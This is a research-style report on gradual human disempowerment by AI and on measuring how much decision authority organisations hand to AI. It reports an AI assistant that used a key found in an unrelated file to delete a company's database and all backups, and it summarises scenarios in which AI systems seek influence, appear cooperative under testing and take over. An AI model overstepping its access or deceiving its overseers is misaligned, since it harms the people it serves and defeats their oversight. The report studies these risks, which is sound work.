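# How much decision authority AI would need for gradual disempowerment, and how to measure it

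## What it means to hand a decision to AI

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in many small steps. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea and distinguished it from the more familiar fear of an abrupt takeover by a system with its own goals. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. Firms, ministries and households pass work and choices to AI because it is cheaper or faster than a person, and each of them may be right to do so. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes the worry as many reasonable delegations that add up until "no human is really deciding anything". Judging how far this has gone requires a unit to count, and the natural unit is a single decision that one organisation hands over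 to AI.

### One contract, four stages

Suppose a hospital group must choose among five firms bidding for a three-year contract to supply surgical gloves. Until now, a purchasing manager has picked the winner. Kulveit and colleagues think firms may increasingly hand the choice of suppliers to AI, along with decisions about hiring and investment.

At the *advice* stage, an AI system reads the five bids, scores them and writes a summary. The manager reads it, calls two hospitals that already buy from the bidders, and picks a winner, possibly the one the system scored lowest. At the *approval* stage, the system picks the winner and drafts the contract, which takes effect only when the manager signs it. At the *intervention* stage, the system signs the contract, sends the order and notifies the manager, who has two days to cancel. At the *unreviewed* stage, the system signs and renews contracts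 and switches suppliers on its own, and the hospital group learns of this only from a line in the quarterly accounts, if at all.

Decision authority is the power to make a decision that takes effect, rather than only advise on it. In the glove case, it passes from the manager to the AI between the approval stage and the intervention stage, when a contract no longer needs the manager's response to go ahead. If the manager is ill for a week, the contract stays unsigned at the approval stage but goes through at the intervention stage.

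People can also lose authority earlier than the stages suggest. Suppose that at the advice stage the system discards two of the five bids as non-compliant and the manager never sees them. The system has then decided against those two firms. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, call this agenda control, meaning influence gained by choosing which options the people who decide get to see. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls it the subtlest way AI could erode human agency, since people cannot notice that an option is missing if they never knew about it.

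Handing over work is different from handing over the decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study of the companies that build the most advanced AI, distinguishes between doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The hospital group could let AI read every bid, check every reference and draft every clause, have a second AI system check the draft, and still leave the decision with the manager. A survey of how much purchasing work AI does would show that it does nearly all of it, but not who decides.

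Giving a system authority may not shift the blame to it either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) counts the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as part of delegation. In the glove case, the system signs the contract, but the hospital group answers for it, and the manager probably has to explain it.

### A ladder of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea machines, and cites the numbered levels of automated driving as a later case. For AI agents, meaning AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps, several later frameworks borrow a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which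 an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement, and names each level after the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plans and runs the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for the user's views | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
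| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs sign-off | Approves, refuses, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, decides and acts throughout | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same agent, tools and request. The user wants help understanding what generative AI has done to the American economy since 2022. With the user as operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when the user clicks a button. With the user as approver, it chooses sources and datasets itself, shows its plan only for information, and asks the user for a login or to confirm the format of the report. With the user as observer, it delivers the finished report.

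The same agent can operate at any level of autonomy, so its level doesn't measure its capability. Autonomy is what someone has chosen to let the system do. Feng and colleagues focus on the choices of developers who build agents, while *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a team at ExxonMobil, focuses on the organisation that uses them. The paper compares autonomy to employment, where a worker may be able to do a job alone and still need a superior's approval. In its scheme, capability sets the maximum level, and the firm picks a level at or below it after weighing the risk, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who will answer for mistakes.

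The two accounts are compatible. The developer, such as a company that sells purchasing software, decides whether the software has an approval button, and the deployer, such as a hospital group, decides whether to leave it switched on. A better model therefore does not by itself transfer any decisions from humans to AI, and test scores cannot measure how much authority has moved. They may indicate how strong the temptation to hand over decisions is. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to competitors that give it up.

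There is little public information about these choices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents, including only those at the collaborator level or above. It records their approval requirements and emergency stops from public documents, without testing the products. These records are evidence of what the products permit, but they don't show which setting a particular hospital has chosen.

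The ladder also rates an agent over a whole task, whereas the four stages of the glove case rate a single decision. An agent at the approver level might ask the manager to sign the glove contract but pick a courier without telling anyone. How much authority the agent has therefore depends on which actions require a signature. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to tell which of its actions are consequential, and that bored approvers may start signing whatever they are sent.

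### Which decisions matter

A consequential decision is one that is hard to undo or that seriously affects people, money or safety. Pistillo and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for decisions inside AI companies. They use "authorization" to mean the power to approve or refuse actions, such as starting an expensive training run or weakening the oversight of AI agents, where a mistake would do grave damage or be difficult to undo.

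Whether a person must approve a decision is separate from whether anyone can undo it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the first depends on how the system is designed, while the second depends on the action itself and how hard it is to roll back in practice. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a programmer, who can reverse the changes a coding agent saves to a version-controlled archive, whereas nobody can reverse the commands an agent sends to an industrial chemical process. The glove contract falls between these, because the hospital group can leave early if it pays a penalty, but by then the losing bidders may have sold their stock elsewhere. An organisation can therefore require a person's signature on every decision and still be unable to go back, and it can drop the signature at little risk where every step is easy to reverse.

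### When the measure and the goal come apart

Someone who hands a decision to an AI system has to tell it what to aim for, and often can specify only a measurable stand-in for the goal. Proxy failure is the harm that comes from pursuing the stand-in after it has diverged from the goal. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of a university department that wants good research and counts publications. At first the count and the research improve together. But time is limited, so the staff stop caring whether papers are original or significant and publish many variations of the same paper, which raises the count while the research gets worse.

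Neth works with a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the goal depends on several features of the world, the proxy tracks only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy drives every neglected feature to its lowest possible value, because resources spent on those features could go to the ones the proxy tracks. In a two-feature example, the goal is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget requires 2^*x* + 2^*y* to stay at or below 20. The best point within the budget has both features at about 3.32, a total of roughly 6.6. A system that maximises *x* alone ends near *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, a total of 4.25. This is worse than starting with both features at 3, a total of 6, but slightly better than starting with both at 2, a total of 4. Neth uses the second case to argue that maximising a proxy doesn't always end badly, and that much depends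 on how far the neglected features can fall.

If the hospital group tells its system to find the lowest price per glove, the price will drop, but the gloves may get worse and more deliveries may arrive late. A minimum standard for deliveries would work like the floor of zero in Neth's example, though it would protect only what someone specified. Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to whole economies. Where markets already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

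### Staying rich, losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that could follow if delegations like this one spread through most of the economy. One is much easier to overlook than the other.

Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than they are now, but lose influence. Wages fall toward zero as a share of national income, and people live on capital, state payments or a basic income, while AI systems control more of the resources and make more of the decisions. Strong economic growth could hide this shift. Something similar can happen in government, where citizens still vote and politicians still pass laws, but AI systems provide the advice, do the drafting and handle much of the implementation.

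Under absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs even though the economy around them is wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on because serving AI is more profitable.

Delegation alone does not lead to either outcome. People have always delegated to lawyers, ministers and pension funds, and have kept ways to change the instructions or take the job back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the existential danger lies in losing those ways permanently. Depending on AI, or losing control for a limited time, is not enough. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. A hospital group that lets an AI system buy its gloves without review has not disempowered anybody. The case looks different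 if the group has dismissed everyone who knew how to buy gloves and every other hospital has done the same.

### Thresholds without numbers

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how much delegation would be too much. Their research questions include "key thresholds or tipping points" and how to tell useful assistance from displacement. Moon and Boudreaux observe that several theories assume a point past which people could no longer reclaim their decisions, and that no widely accepted metrics measure how close we are to it. They recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields, set field by field. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 question as a research priority and calls for a formal framework that would define gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*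 gives an interval in its discussion of permanent disempowerment, but cautions that the interval is not "a calibrated scale or a universal threshold".

The stories of gradual disempowerment nonetheless imply conditions, and four of them lend themselves to measurement:

- The economic-share threshold: AI settles, with no person deciding the case, more than half the value of decisions in sectors that make up most of the economy.
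- The approval threshold: people stop fewer than half of the bad consequential decisions before they take effect.
- The opacity threshold: in most consequential cases overseers learn of a decision, or understand it, too late to undo it.
- The reversibility threshold: withdrawing AI would stop an essential function for longer than those who depend on it can bear.

The halves in this list are provisional numbers that this report proposes, without a source, for thresholds that the stories leave vague. The report uses one half because a person still settles the typical decision or catches the typical mistake on one side of it, but not on the other. Nobody has shown that human influence collapses at that point. It might collapse earlier if the decisions that AI settles constrain all the rest, as when a purchasing system's commitments in January determine what the manager can afford in June. It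 might also survive well past one half if people keep the few decisions on which the others depend.

Because the choice of marker is open to dispute, it makes sense to try one quarter and three quarters as well. If AI settled 5 percent of the value of decisions across most of the economy, the total would fall below all three markers and the choice would not matter. At 40 percent, the result would depend on the marker, and anyone reporting it should say so. Reversibility has to be handled slightly differently because it compares two lengths of time for a single function, such as how long a hospital can go without new supplies and how long it would need to rebuild a purchasing office. The marker then applies to the share of essential functions that would take longer to rebuild than people could go without them.

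## What each story requires AI to decide

Kulveit and colleagues discuss three earlier accounts of people gradually losing control. Those accounts and their own end in much the same place but differ in which decisions AI must take over along the way. An account that needs AI to run most of the economy calls for different evidence from one that needs it to run only the power grid. Each account is a chain of causes, so delegating a decision to AI is essential to the account if the chain would break when people kept that decision for themselves.

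### A slow loss of steering

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two kinds of AI failure. In one, people slowly lose the ability to steer society, and in the other, there is a sudden breakdown. He expects the two to interact, and offers them as an alternative to the stock image of a malicious AI system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

The slow loss starts with machine learning, which improves software by trial and error against a score and so does best where success is easy to measure over a short time. For example, it is much better at finding out what persuades Bob to vote for Alice than at helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote. As the method improves, institutions get far better at reaching goals they can count, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper, but make less progress on preventing crime or giving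 people real control over resources.

Companies, police forces and legislatures then use this power to pursue proxies for what people want, which is proxy failure on the scale of a society. For a while, people notice when a proxy goes wrong and choose a better one or ban the abuse. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people leave those to trial and error as well, with another easily measured target. Any large reform then has to overcome millions of systems that each pursue a simple goal. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a time, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

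Many people in this story keep their formal powers. Investors still own companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has changed something. Politicians still pass laws, but the laws increasingly just look like solutions while the problems go unnoticed. The story therefore requires people to give AI the job of noticing when a measure no longer tracks its goal and replacing it. The hospital group in the earlier example could let a system choose every glove supplier and still steer it, as long as somebody could find out that the gloves were tearing and change the system's goal.

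One objection is that AI could help with the correcting. A commenter on Christiano's post expected people to solve this part of the problem more or less by default, because more capable systems would also improve human reasoning. The objection is serious, but it assumes that people can tell good help from help that only looks good. The story gives reason to doubt this, since trial and error would favor advice that people rate highly.

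### A sudden breakdown

The breakdown starts from a different worry, that training might produce systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible patterns of behaviour and keeps the ones that score well. Some of those patterns might aim at gaining influence, and they would score well too, since a good score is how a system gets put to use. Christiano does not claim to know how often this would happen, but he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default. Tests may not help much, because if developers give more influence to systems that seem cooperative, seeming cooperative becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence.

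Such systems spread because they make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears, but if organisations deal well with the small failures they may never get a medium-sized warning. Dependence grows until society could no longer recover from "a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. At that point a system that seeks influence may gain more from a breakdown than from good behaviour. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then pushes a few systems into situations unlike their training. Their failures disrupt other systems, frightened people make matters worse, and humanity is left with capable systems that it probably cannot remove. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and no person or machine carries it out.

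This story requires AI to run functions that society needs to survive, and society to have lost any other way to run them. It does not require AI to make most decisions. The post doesn't specify which functions matter. One reader who returned to it later complained of this vagueness, asked whether AI would have to control armies or basic infrastructure for the failure to be irrecoverable, and lowered his confidence in the scenario.

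In another exchange under the post, a commenter objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and would therefore police one another. He thought coordinating against people would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had about as much as a country. If he is right, the breakdown requires a few systems that each have about as much authority as a state. But it could also happen without coordination, if many copies of one model failed in the same way at the same time.

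### How long the gap between them might be

The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the post misled readers into imagining a future without robot armies. In his view, AI systems that pursue badly chosen goals or seek influence would end up controlling military force that people could not defeat. Christiano accepted that he had described the end state badly but defended his emphasis on the earlier stage, arguing that by the time robot armies are killing people, the chance to prevent it has long gone.

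He also expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before the singularity, a period of runaway technological progress, and conceded that the slow loss of steering "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker. When Shulman pressed him, he agreed that a robot takeover would follow shortly afterwards in calendar time. He guessed the gap would be on the order of a year, depending mostly on how early things went wrong.

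Shulman doubted that the in-between condition was stable. He thought that if people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and to undo harms such as feeds that maximise clicks. If they had lost the power to undo those harms, they would keep losing power until they had almost none. He could imagine a mixed outcome, though, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's automated state and army stayed under human control.

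These are guesses from a 2019 comment thread, where Christiano also wrote that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. Still, if the gap is about a year, an annual statistic would give one reading, or none, between the loss of steering and the takeover. Anyone relying on it would have to act on signs that people can no longer correct AI systems, without waiting for proof that society cannot recover if those systems fail.

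### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. In its "production web" story, no single system seeks power, and the story illustrates harm for which no company, army or movement is mainly responsible.

It begins with software that advises managers. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and versions of it spread through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives. Within a few years software and robots can do almost any job more cheaply than people. Average quality of life improves almost everywhere, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Firms that insist on human workers cannot match the prices of automated competitors, and nearly all of them either automate fully or close. Critch and Russell then reduce the rest to a mechanism, which runs roughly as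 follows:

1. AI spreads during a period when it helps the people who use it.
2. Firms hand over control gradually, because automated firms work faster internally and close deals faster with one another.
3. People cannot agree on when, or how far, to slow down or stop.
4. The automated firms come to supply each other in a closed loop, and nothing in their trade rewards them any longer for protecting people.

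For this story to happen, AI must run a whole chain of trade with no person in it. The chain forms a loop that joins materials, real estate, construction, utilities, and freight and logistics to a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. The share of decisions that AI makes is only a rough guide to whether the loop is closed, because that depends on how the firms are connected. AI could make 60 percent of decisions by value in every industry without closing a loop, if each supply chain still ran through one firm where a person decided. Conversely, a loop could close in those six industries while people still ran schools, shops and hospitals.

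The harm also requires dependence. People eventually realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but by then the facilities are too widespread, well protected and necessary for anyone to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run short. The best ending the story offers is a planned shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine.

Secrecy plays a smaller part. Auditors learn little because the companies leave no records that people can easily read, and board members cannot tell whether the firms still serve humanity or merely appease it. This delays the alarm but doesn't cause the disaster, since people eventually find out and still cannot stop the companies. The failure to agree, the third step in the list, is probably the least certain step. Critch and Russell compare AI to the oil and tobacco industries, which resisted regulation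 for years, but they also point to American food safety, where regulators test food and drugs and require legible records from shops and pharmacies to keep out harms that no individual consumer could detect. If governments demanded similar records from automated firms early enough, the loop might never close.

### Losing the need for people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with people's current role as both workers and consumers. American workers receive about 60 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. On these figures, the economy is mainly people producing things for other people.

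The paper's central claim is that this need for human participation keeps economies, states and cultures roughly in line with human interests. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems depend on their labour and cooperation. A café serves a customer because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because somebody needs her work. Governments pay for schools partly because they need skilled taxpayers. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order.

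AI undoes this by becoming a better substitute for people in nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines replaced them only in narrow tasks. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon make worthless, which makes the replacement more likely. Workers then stop receiving most of the income. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-funded states are less responsive now. Automating the police and army removes the people who might have refused orders.

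Remedies can backfire. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages but leaves citizens relying on a government that no longer depends on them.

This story requires people to hand over work first and decisions second. Suppose AI did almost all the work while people still made every important decision. People would lose their implicit influence but keep their explicit influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the explicit influence would last, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and competition would punish firms that tried. The argument therefore requires people to lose both kinds of influence. If people without jobs could still reliably stop bad decisions, they would have kept a real form of control, and the argument would fail at that step.

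The 60 and 70 percent figures describe a starting point, not thresholds, and neither measures how many decisions AI makes. They can't be added together, because the first is the share of national income that workers earn and the second is the share that households spend. If labour's share fell to 30 percent while dividends and public payments held consumer spending at 70, shops would look as busy as ever even though workers had lost half their influence over the economy. Wages could also mislead. In the paper's simplified model, they rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so a decade of good pay would not be proof of safety. This is presumably why the paper also proposes tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

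### Damage that adds up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which a superintelligent system causes in a single event, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the perfect storm MISTER, for the initials of its elements: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Forged media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then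 an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and distrust stops governments from cooperating. Small errors in the AI systems behind health care and communications grow into large ones, and regional conflicts become wars.

Kasirzadeh's numbers are part of a story and don't come from a forecast. She leaves setting any critical threshold to later work, and suggests that researchers base it on risk assessment, past trends and expert opinion, and keep updating it.

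Few of the events depend on anyone handing a decision to AI. Criminals use it to attack the grid, propagandists use it to forge videos, and governments use it to watch their citizens. Automated trading and hospital AI systems do involve delegation, but even if a person approved every purchase, trade and diagnosis in 2040, the power would still fail. The story requires a society that can no longer absorb shocks, and AI can bring that about as a tool that people use.

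Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. The example shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is little evidence that recovery would fail, and most economies did recover from the pandemic.

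### The stories against the four thresholds

In the table below, a threshold is "required" if the story cannot happen unless society crosses it. It is "helpful" if crossing it makes the outcome more likely or worse but is not necessary, and "not needed" if none of the story's steps involve it. The ratings are judgements based on the causal steps above and do not appear in any of the four works.

| Story | Economic share | Approval | Opacity | Reversibility |
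|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loss of steering | Helpful | Required | Required | Helpful |
| Sudden breakdown | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Required |
| Production web | Required | Required | Helpful | Required |
| Gradual disempowerment | Required | Required | Helpful | Helpful |
| Accumulating damage | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful |

Approval is rated only helpful to the sudden breakdown because the systems behave well until the crisis. People could stop nine bad decisions in ten on ordinary days and still fail to stop the ones made during the crisis. Overseers could also understand every decision such a system made and miss its motive. For gradual disempowerment, reversibility is rated only helpful because people can lose the power to withdraw AI before they lose the skills to replace it. For example, a town may still know how to run its waterworks but have no way to make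 the owner hand them back.

Accumulating damage needs the least delegation. A government could keep AI well below all four thresholds and still suffer this catastrophe, so this story is a poor guide to how much authority is too much. The government would learn more about this risk by watching its power grid and the level of public trust.

Among the stories in which handing over decisions does the harm, the sudden breakdown requires AI to have the least decision authority. Only one threshold has to be crossed, and only in the functions society cannot live without, which may be a modest part of the economy. But this story also assumes, as the others don't, that training produces systems that seek influence, or at least systems that fail together. The slow loss of steering can happen even with systems that do exactly what their targets reward. Someone who doubts that AI systems will develop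 aims of their own should therefore worry most about the approval and opacity thresholds, and someone who thinks it likely should look first at reversibility.

### Why the markers sit at one half

The stories also bear on where each marker should go, and the case for one half is stronger for some thresholds than for others.

For economic share, the marker of one half is based on Kulveit and colleagues' description of the present economy as primarily human because people account for more than half of supply and more than half of demand. Applying it to decisions assumes that a share of decisions means something similar to a share of income, which nobody has shown. The production web is a reason to try one quarter as well, because six industries could form a closed loop while people still controlled the rest of the economy.

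Where AI decisions need human approval, a bad decision is more likely than not to go through if the probability that people stop it is below one half. But a system that works by trial and error can try again. Suppose a purchasing system proposes a bad contract, the manager refuses it, and the system submits a variation. If people stop each version with a probability of one half, independently each time, they stop three versions in a row only one time in eight. With a probability of three quarters, they stop all three about 42 percent of the time. People could therefore lose control to a persistent system while still stopping most bad decisions, so three quarters may be a better marker than one half for the slow loss of steering.

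The threshold for opacity is one half because people correct mistakes by learning from cases. As long as overseers understand most consequential cases in time, they can still learn from a typical failure and repair it. Once they fail to understand more than half in time, a typical failure becomes permanent before anyone understands it. This assumes the cases they miss are ordinary. If they miss mainly the largest and most complex decisions, missing one quarter would already be serious.

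The reversibility marker is the hardest to defend. It is set at half of essential functions, but these functions depend on each other. In Kasirzadeh's blackout scenario, the loss of electricity alone could bring down markets, hospitals and communications. One quarter is a safer marker, and a single function such as the power supply could be enough. One half is useful mainly for keeping the four readings comparable.

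### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) credits Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh with bringing economics, politics and culture into a debate that had been mostly about machines. But he argues that their accounts remain technologically deterministic, meaning that technology develops under its own momentum and society merely receives the effects.

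Jedlička says that both accounts include feedback that reinforces the danger but omit feedback that would limit it. People react to what they believe about AI, and those beliefs can change events, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People also organise against new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. He expects groups that depend on AI for their living to defend it against groups that have lost work and autonomy to it. He also thinks AI will spread differently in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions are very different, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely.

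From this he draws the idea of a social singularity, a break in social life that is caused by people expecting transformative AI and may come before the technology does. A warning about disempowerment could then provoke enough resistance to prevent the outcome it predicts.

Part of the charge is overstated. Kasirzadeh's sketch of accumulating risk includes local recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance, although their resistance leads governments to watch them more closely. One open problem she names is how to detect when negative feedback can no longer hold a process back. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and list measures to slow disempowerment.

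The better reply is that resistance depends on leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and an uprising has a chance because soldiers may refuse to fire. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI removes these sources of leverage. The Luddites and the striking writers acted while they still had some, so their cases show that people resist, but not that resistance would succeed once that leverage is gone. Jedlička notes that even the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. The two sides disagree mostly about whether a serious revolt would come before or after people become unnecessary.

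Uneven adoption has a similar but weaker answer. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries restrain AI and others don't, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence, and the rest will feel pressure to follow. This is a reason to fear that disempowerment will spread, but it doesn't show that it must become global, so Shulman's patchwork of human-run and machine-run states remains possible.

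Jedlička concedes that some paths may lead to the disempowerment these accounts describe, and that events could follow them for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. He also accepts that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. He warns against trusting too much in past escapes, because societies that did not survive left no one to describe what happened.

His critique is best read as an argument about likelihood. It gives good reasons to think that the chains will break, branch or stall more often than the stories suggest, but it does not change what each chain requires. It does affect measurement, because a global average could hide both a country that had crossed a threshold and one where protest had pushed AI back. AI's decision authority therefore needs to be measured country by country, or at a smaller scale.

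### Whether institutions were ever aligned

The argument from human participation faces a different objection. Kulveit and colleagues describe today's economies, cultures and states as "fairly aligned" with what people want. A sceptic can answer that these institutions never were, and can cite the paper's own examples of human trafficking, the tobacco industry's campaigns to sway governments and public opinion, legally enforced discrimination, and states that seized their citizens' property. If institutions already serve narrow interests, most people may have little influence for AI to take away.

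In a footnote, the paper defines alignment as the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and acknowledges that this alignment is incomplete and may be unjust. The argument requires only that people's participation keeps alignment above zero. According to the paper, the system still relied on people in every past case of oppression, which left them some influence and meant that it would eventually collapse if it failed to meet basic needs. An economy that could run without people would lack even that limit. The reply works because the argument no longer depends on how good institutions are, only on whether their reliance on people sets a minimum.

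Disempowerment might take less AI in countries with weak institutions, since a regulator that already fails to stop known abuses has less control to lose. A single threshold for all countries would then be too high for those with weak institutions.

The other difficulty is that a reading below a marker counts as evidence of disempowerment only alongside a baseline, taken either before the handover or from a similar organisation that has not yet made one. Suppose an auditor finds that people stop 30 percent of the bad contracts that an AI system proposes at a hospital group. That falls below the approval marker and looks like a loss of control. But if people there also stopped 30 percent of bad contracts when human staff drafted them, the figure gives no evidence that the AI changed anything.

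## Choosing what to count as a handed-over decision

An assessor has to choose what to count before using a marker of one half, because the same organisation can look almost fully automated by one measure and barely automated by another. The assessor could count the tasks that AI does or the decisions it settles, weight those decisions by the money or safety at stake, or ask who could have changed the outcome.

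### Tasks, decisions and money

Suppose three hospital groups each complete 1,000 purchasing tasks a month, such as checking a reference or matching an invoice to an order. Each also makes 200 purchasing decisions and spends $10 million. At Northfield, AI does 900 of the tasks and makes 60 of the decisions with no person deciding the case. These are all orders of about $5,000. At Eastbrook, AI does 500 tasks and makes 120 decisions worth about $10,000 each. At Southgate, it does 200 tasks and makes ten decisions, but these are annual contracts worth $700,000 each.

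| Hospital group | AI's share of tasks | AI's share of decisions | AI's share of spending decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| Eastbrook | 50% | 60% | 12% |
| Southgate | 20% | 5% | 70% |

Northfield ranks first by tasks, second by decisions and last by money. Southgate ranks last by tasks and decisions, but AI commits 70% of the money Southgate spends.

Tasks are usually the easiest to count, but counting them reveals the least about authority. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the figures AI companies disclose, such as the share of code that AI writes, risk measuring quantity over quality and will soon be useless because they are close to their maximum. They cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. The company ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and they generated more text than one person could read in 3,500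 years of full-time work, which makes any ratio of AI work to human work enormous. Anthropic's Claude models write more than 90 percent of the code that goes into the company's codebase. Yet according to Pistillo and colleagues, people at the leading companies still make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead with something, such as releasing a model.

Counting decisions comes closer to measuring authority, but it requires a rule for where one decision ends and the next begins. If Southgate replaces a three-year contract with monthly orders, one decision becomes 36, although nobody has gained or lost any power. Measuring decisions by the money involved avoids this problem because the 36 orders add up to the same sum. Money can also be added up across firms, which any estimate for a whole economy requires, so it is the better unit for the economic-share threshold.

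Dollar value is a poor measure of how much a decision matters for safety. A $300 order for the wrong ventilator filter could kill a patient, and a decision to send someone home from hospital has no price. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies instead list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving large training runs or shutting down AI agents. An assessor can then check whether people still make each one. But a company that writes its own list can leave off decisions it has already handed over to AI.

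Standing instructions also make it hard to tell who made a decision. A manager might tell the purchasing software to reorder the same gloves from the same supplier at the agreed price whenever stock falls below 500 boxes. The software then places hundreds of orders, but the manager has already decided them all. If the instruction is only to keep gloves in stock, the software chooses the supplier, price and date. The orders could look identical in the accounts. A sensible rule is to count a decision as handed over to AI when the instruction left the outcome open.

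### Who could have changed the outcome

Even a careful count of who signs off on each decision can mislead. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) cites Aghion and Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, held by whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, adds that organisations can delegate authority at several stages of a decision, including the early stage of interpreting information and ranking it by importance.

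AI can also make decisions that nobody delegated to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* advises assessors to consider both what a system is permitted to do and what it can actually cause, since its technical access may exceed its authorisation. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), an opinion article in The Washington Stand, retells a case from April 2026. An AI assistant working for a company called PocketOS ran into a login error, found a digital key in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's customer database and every backup in nine seconds. The company eventually got its data back. A register of delegated decisions would not have included the deletion, because nobody had delegated that decision.

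The remaining option is to ask, for each decision, which people could have brought about a different result with the rules, information and time they had. If the finance director at Southgate sees every contract and has a week to cancel it, she could change all ten. At Northfield, people decide 97 percent of spending, but AI might discard most of the bids before anyone sees them. People there might then have less control over their large contracts than people at Southgate, although the money column suggests the opposite. This unit takes more work to measure, because an assessor has to investigate how each decision came about and cannot read the answer from the accounts.

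### Decisive coalitions

In April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux published a formal model of this question based on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. A coalition is decisive for option *x* over option *y* if the group chooses *x* over *y* whenever every member of the coalition prefers *x*, whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. A dictator is a minimal decisive coalition of one.

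Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups can settle a decision), minimal coalition size (how few members are enough), and composition (which members are people and which are AI).

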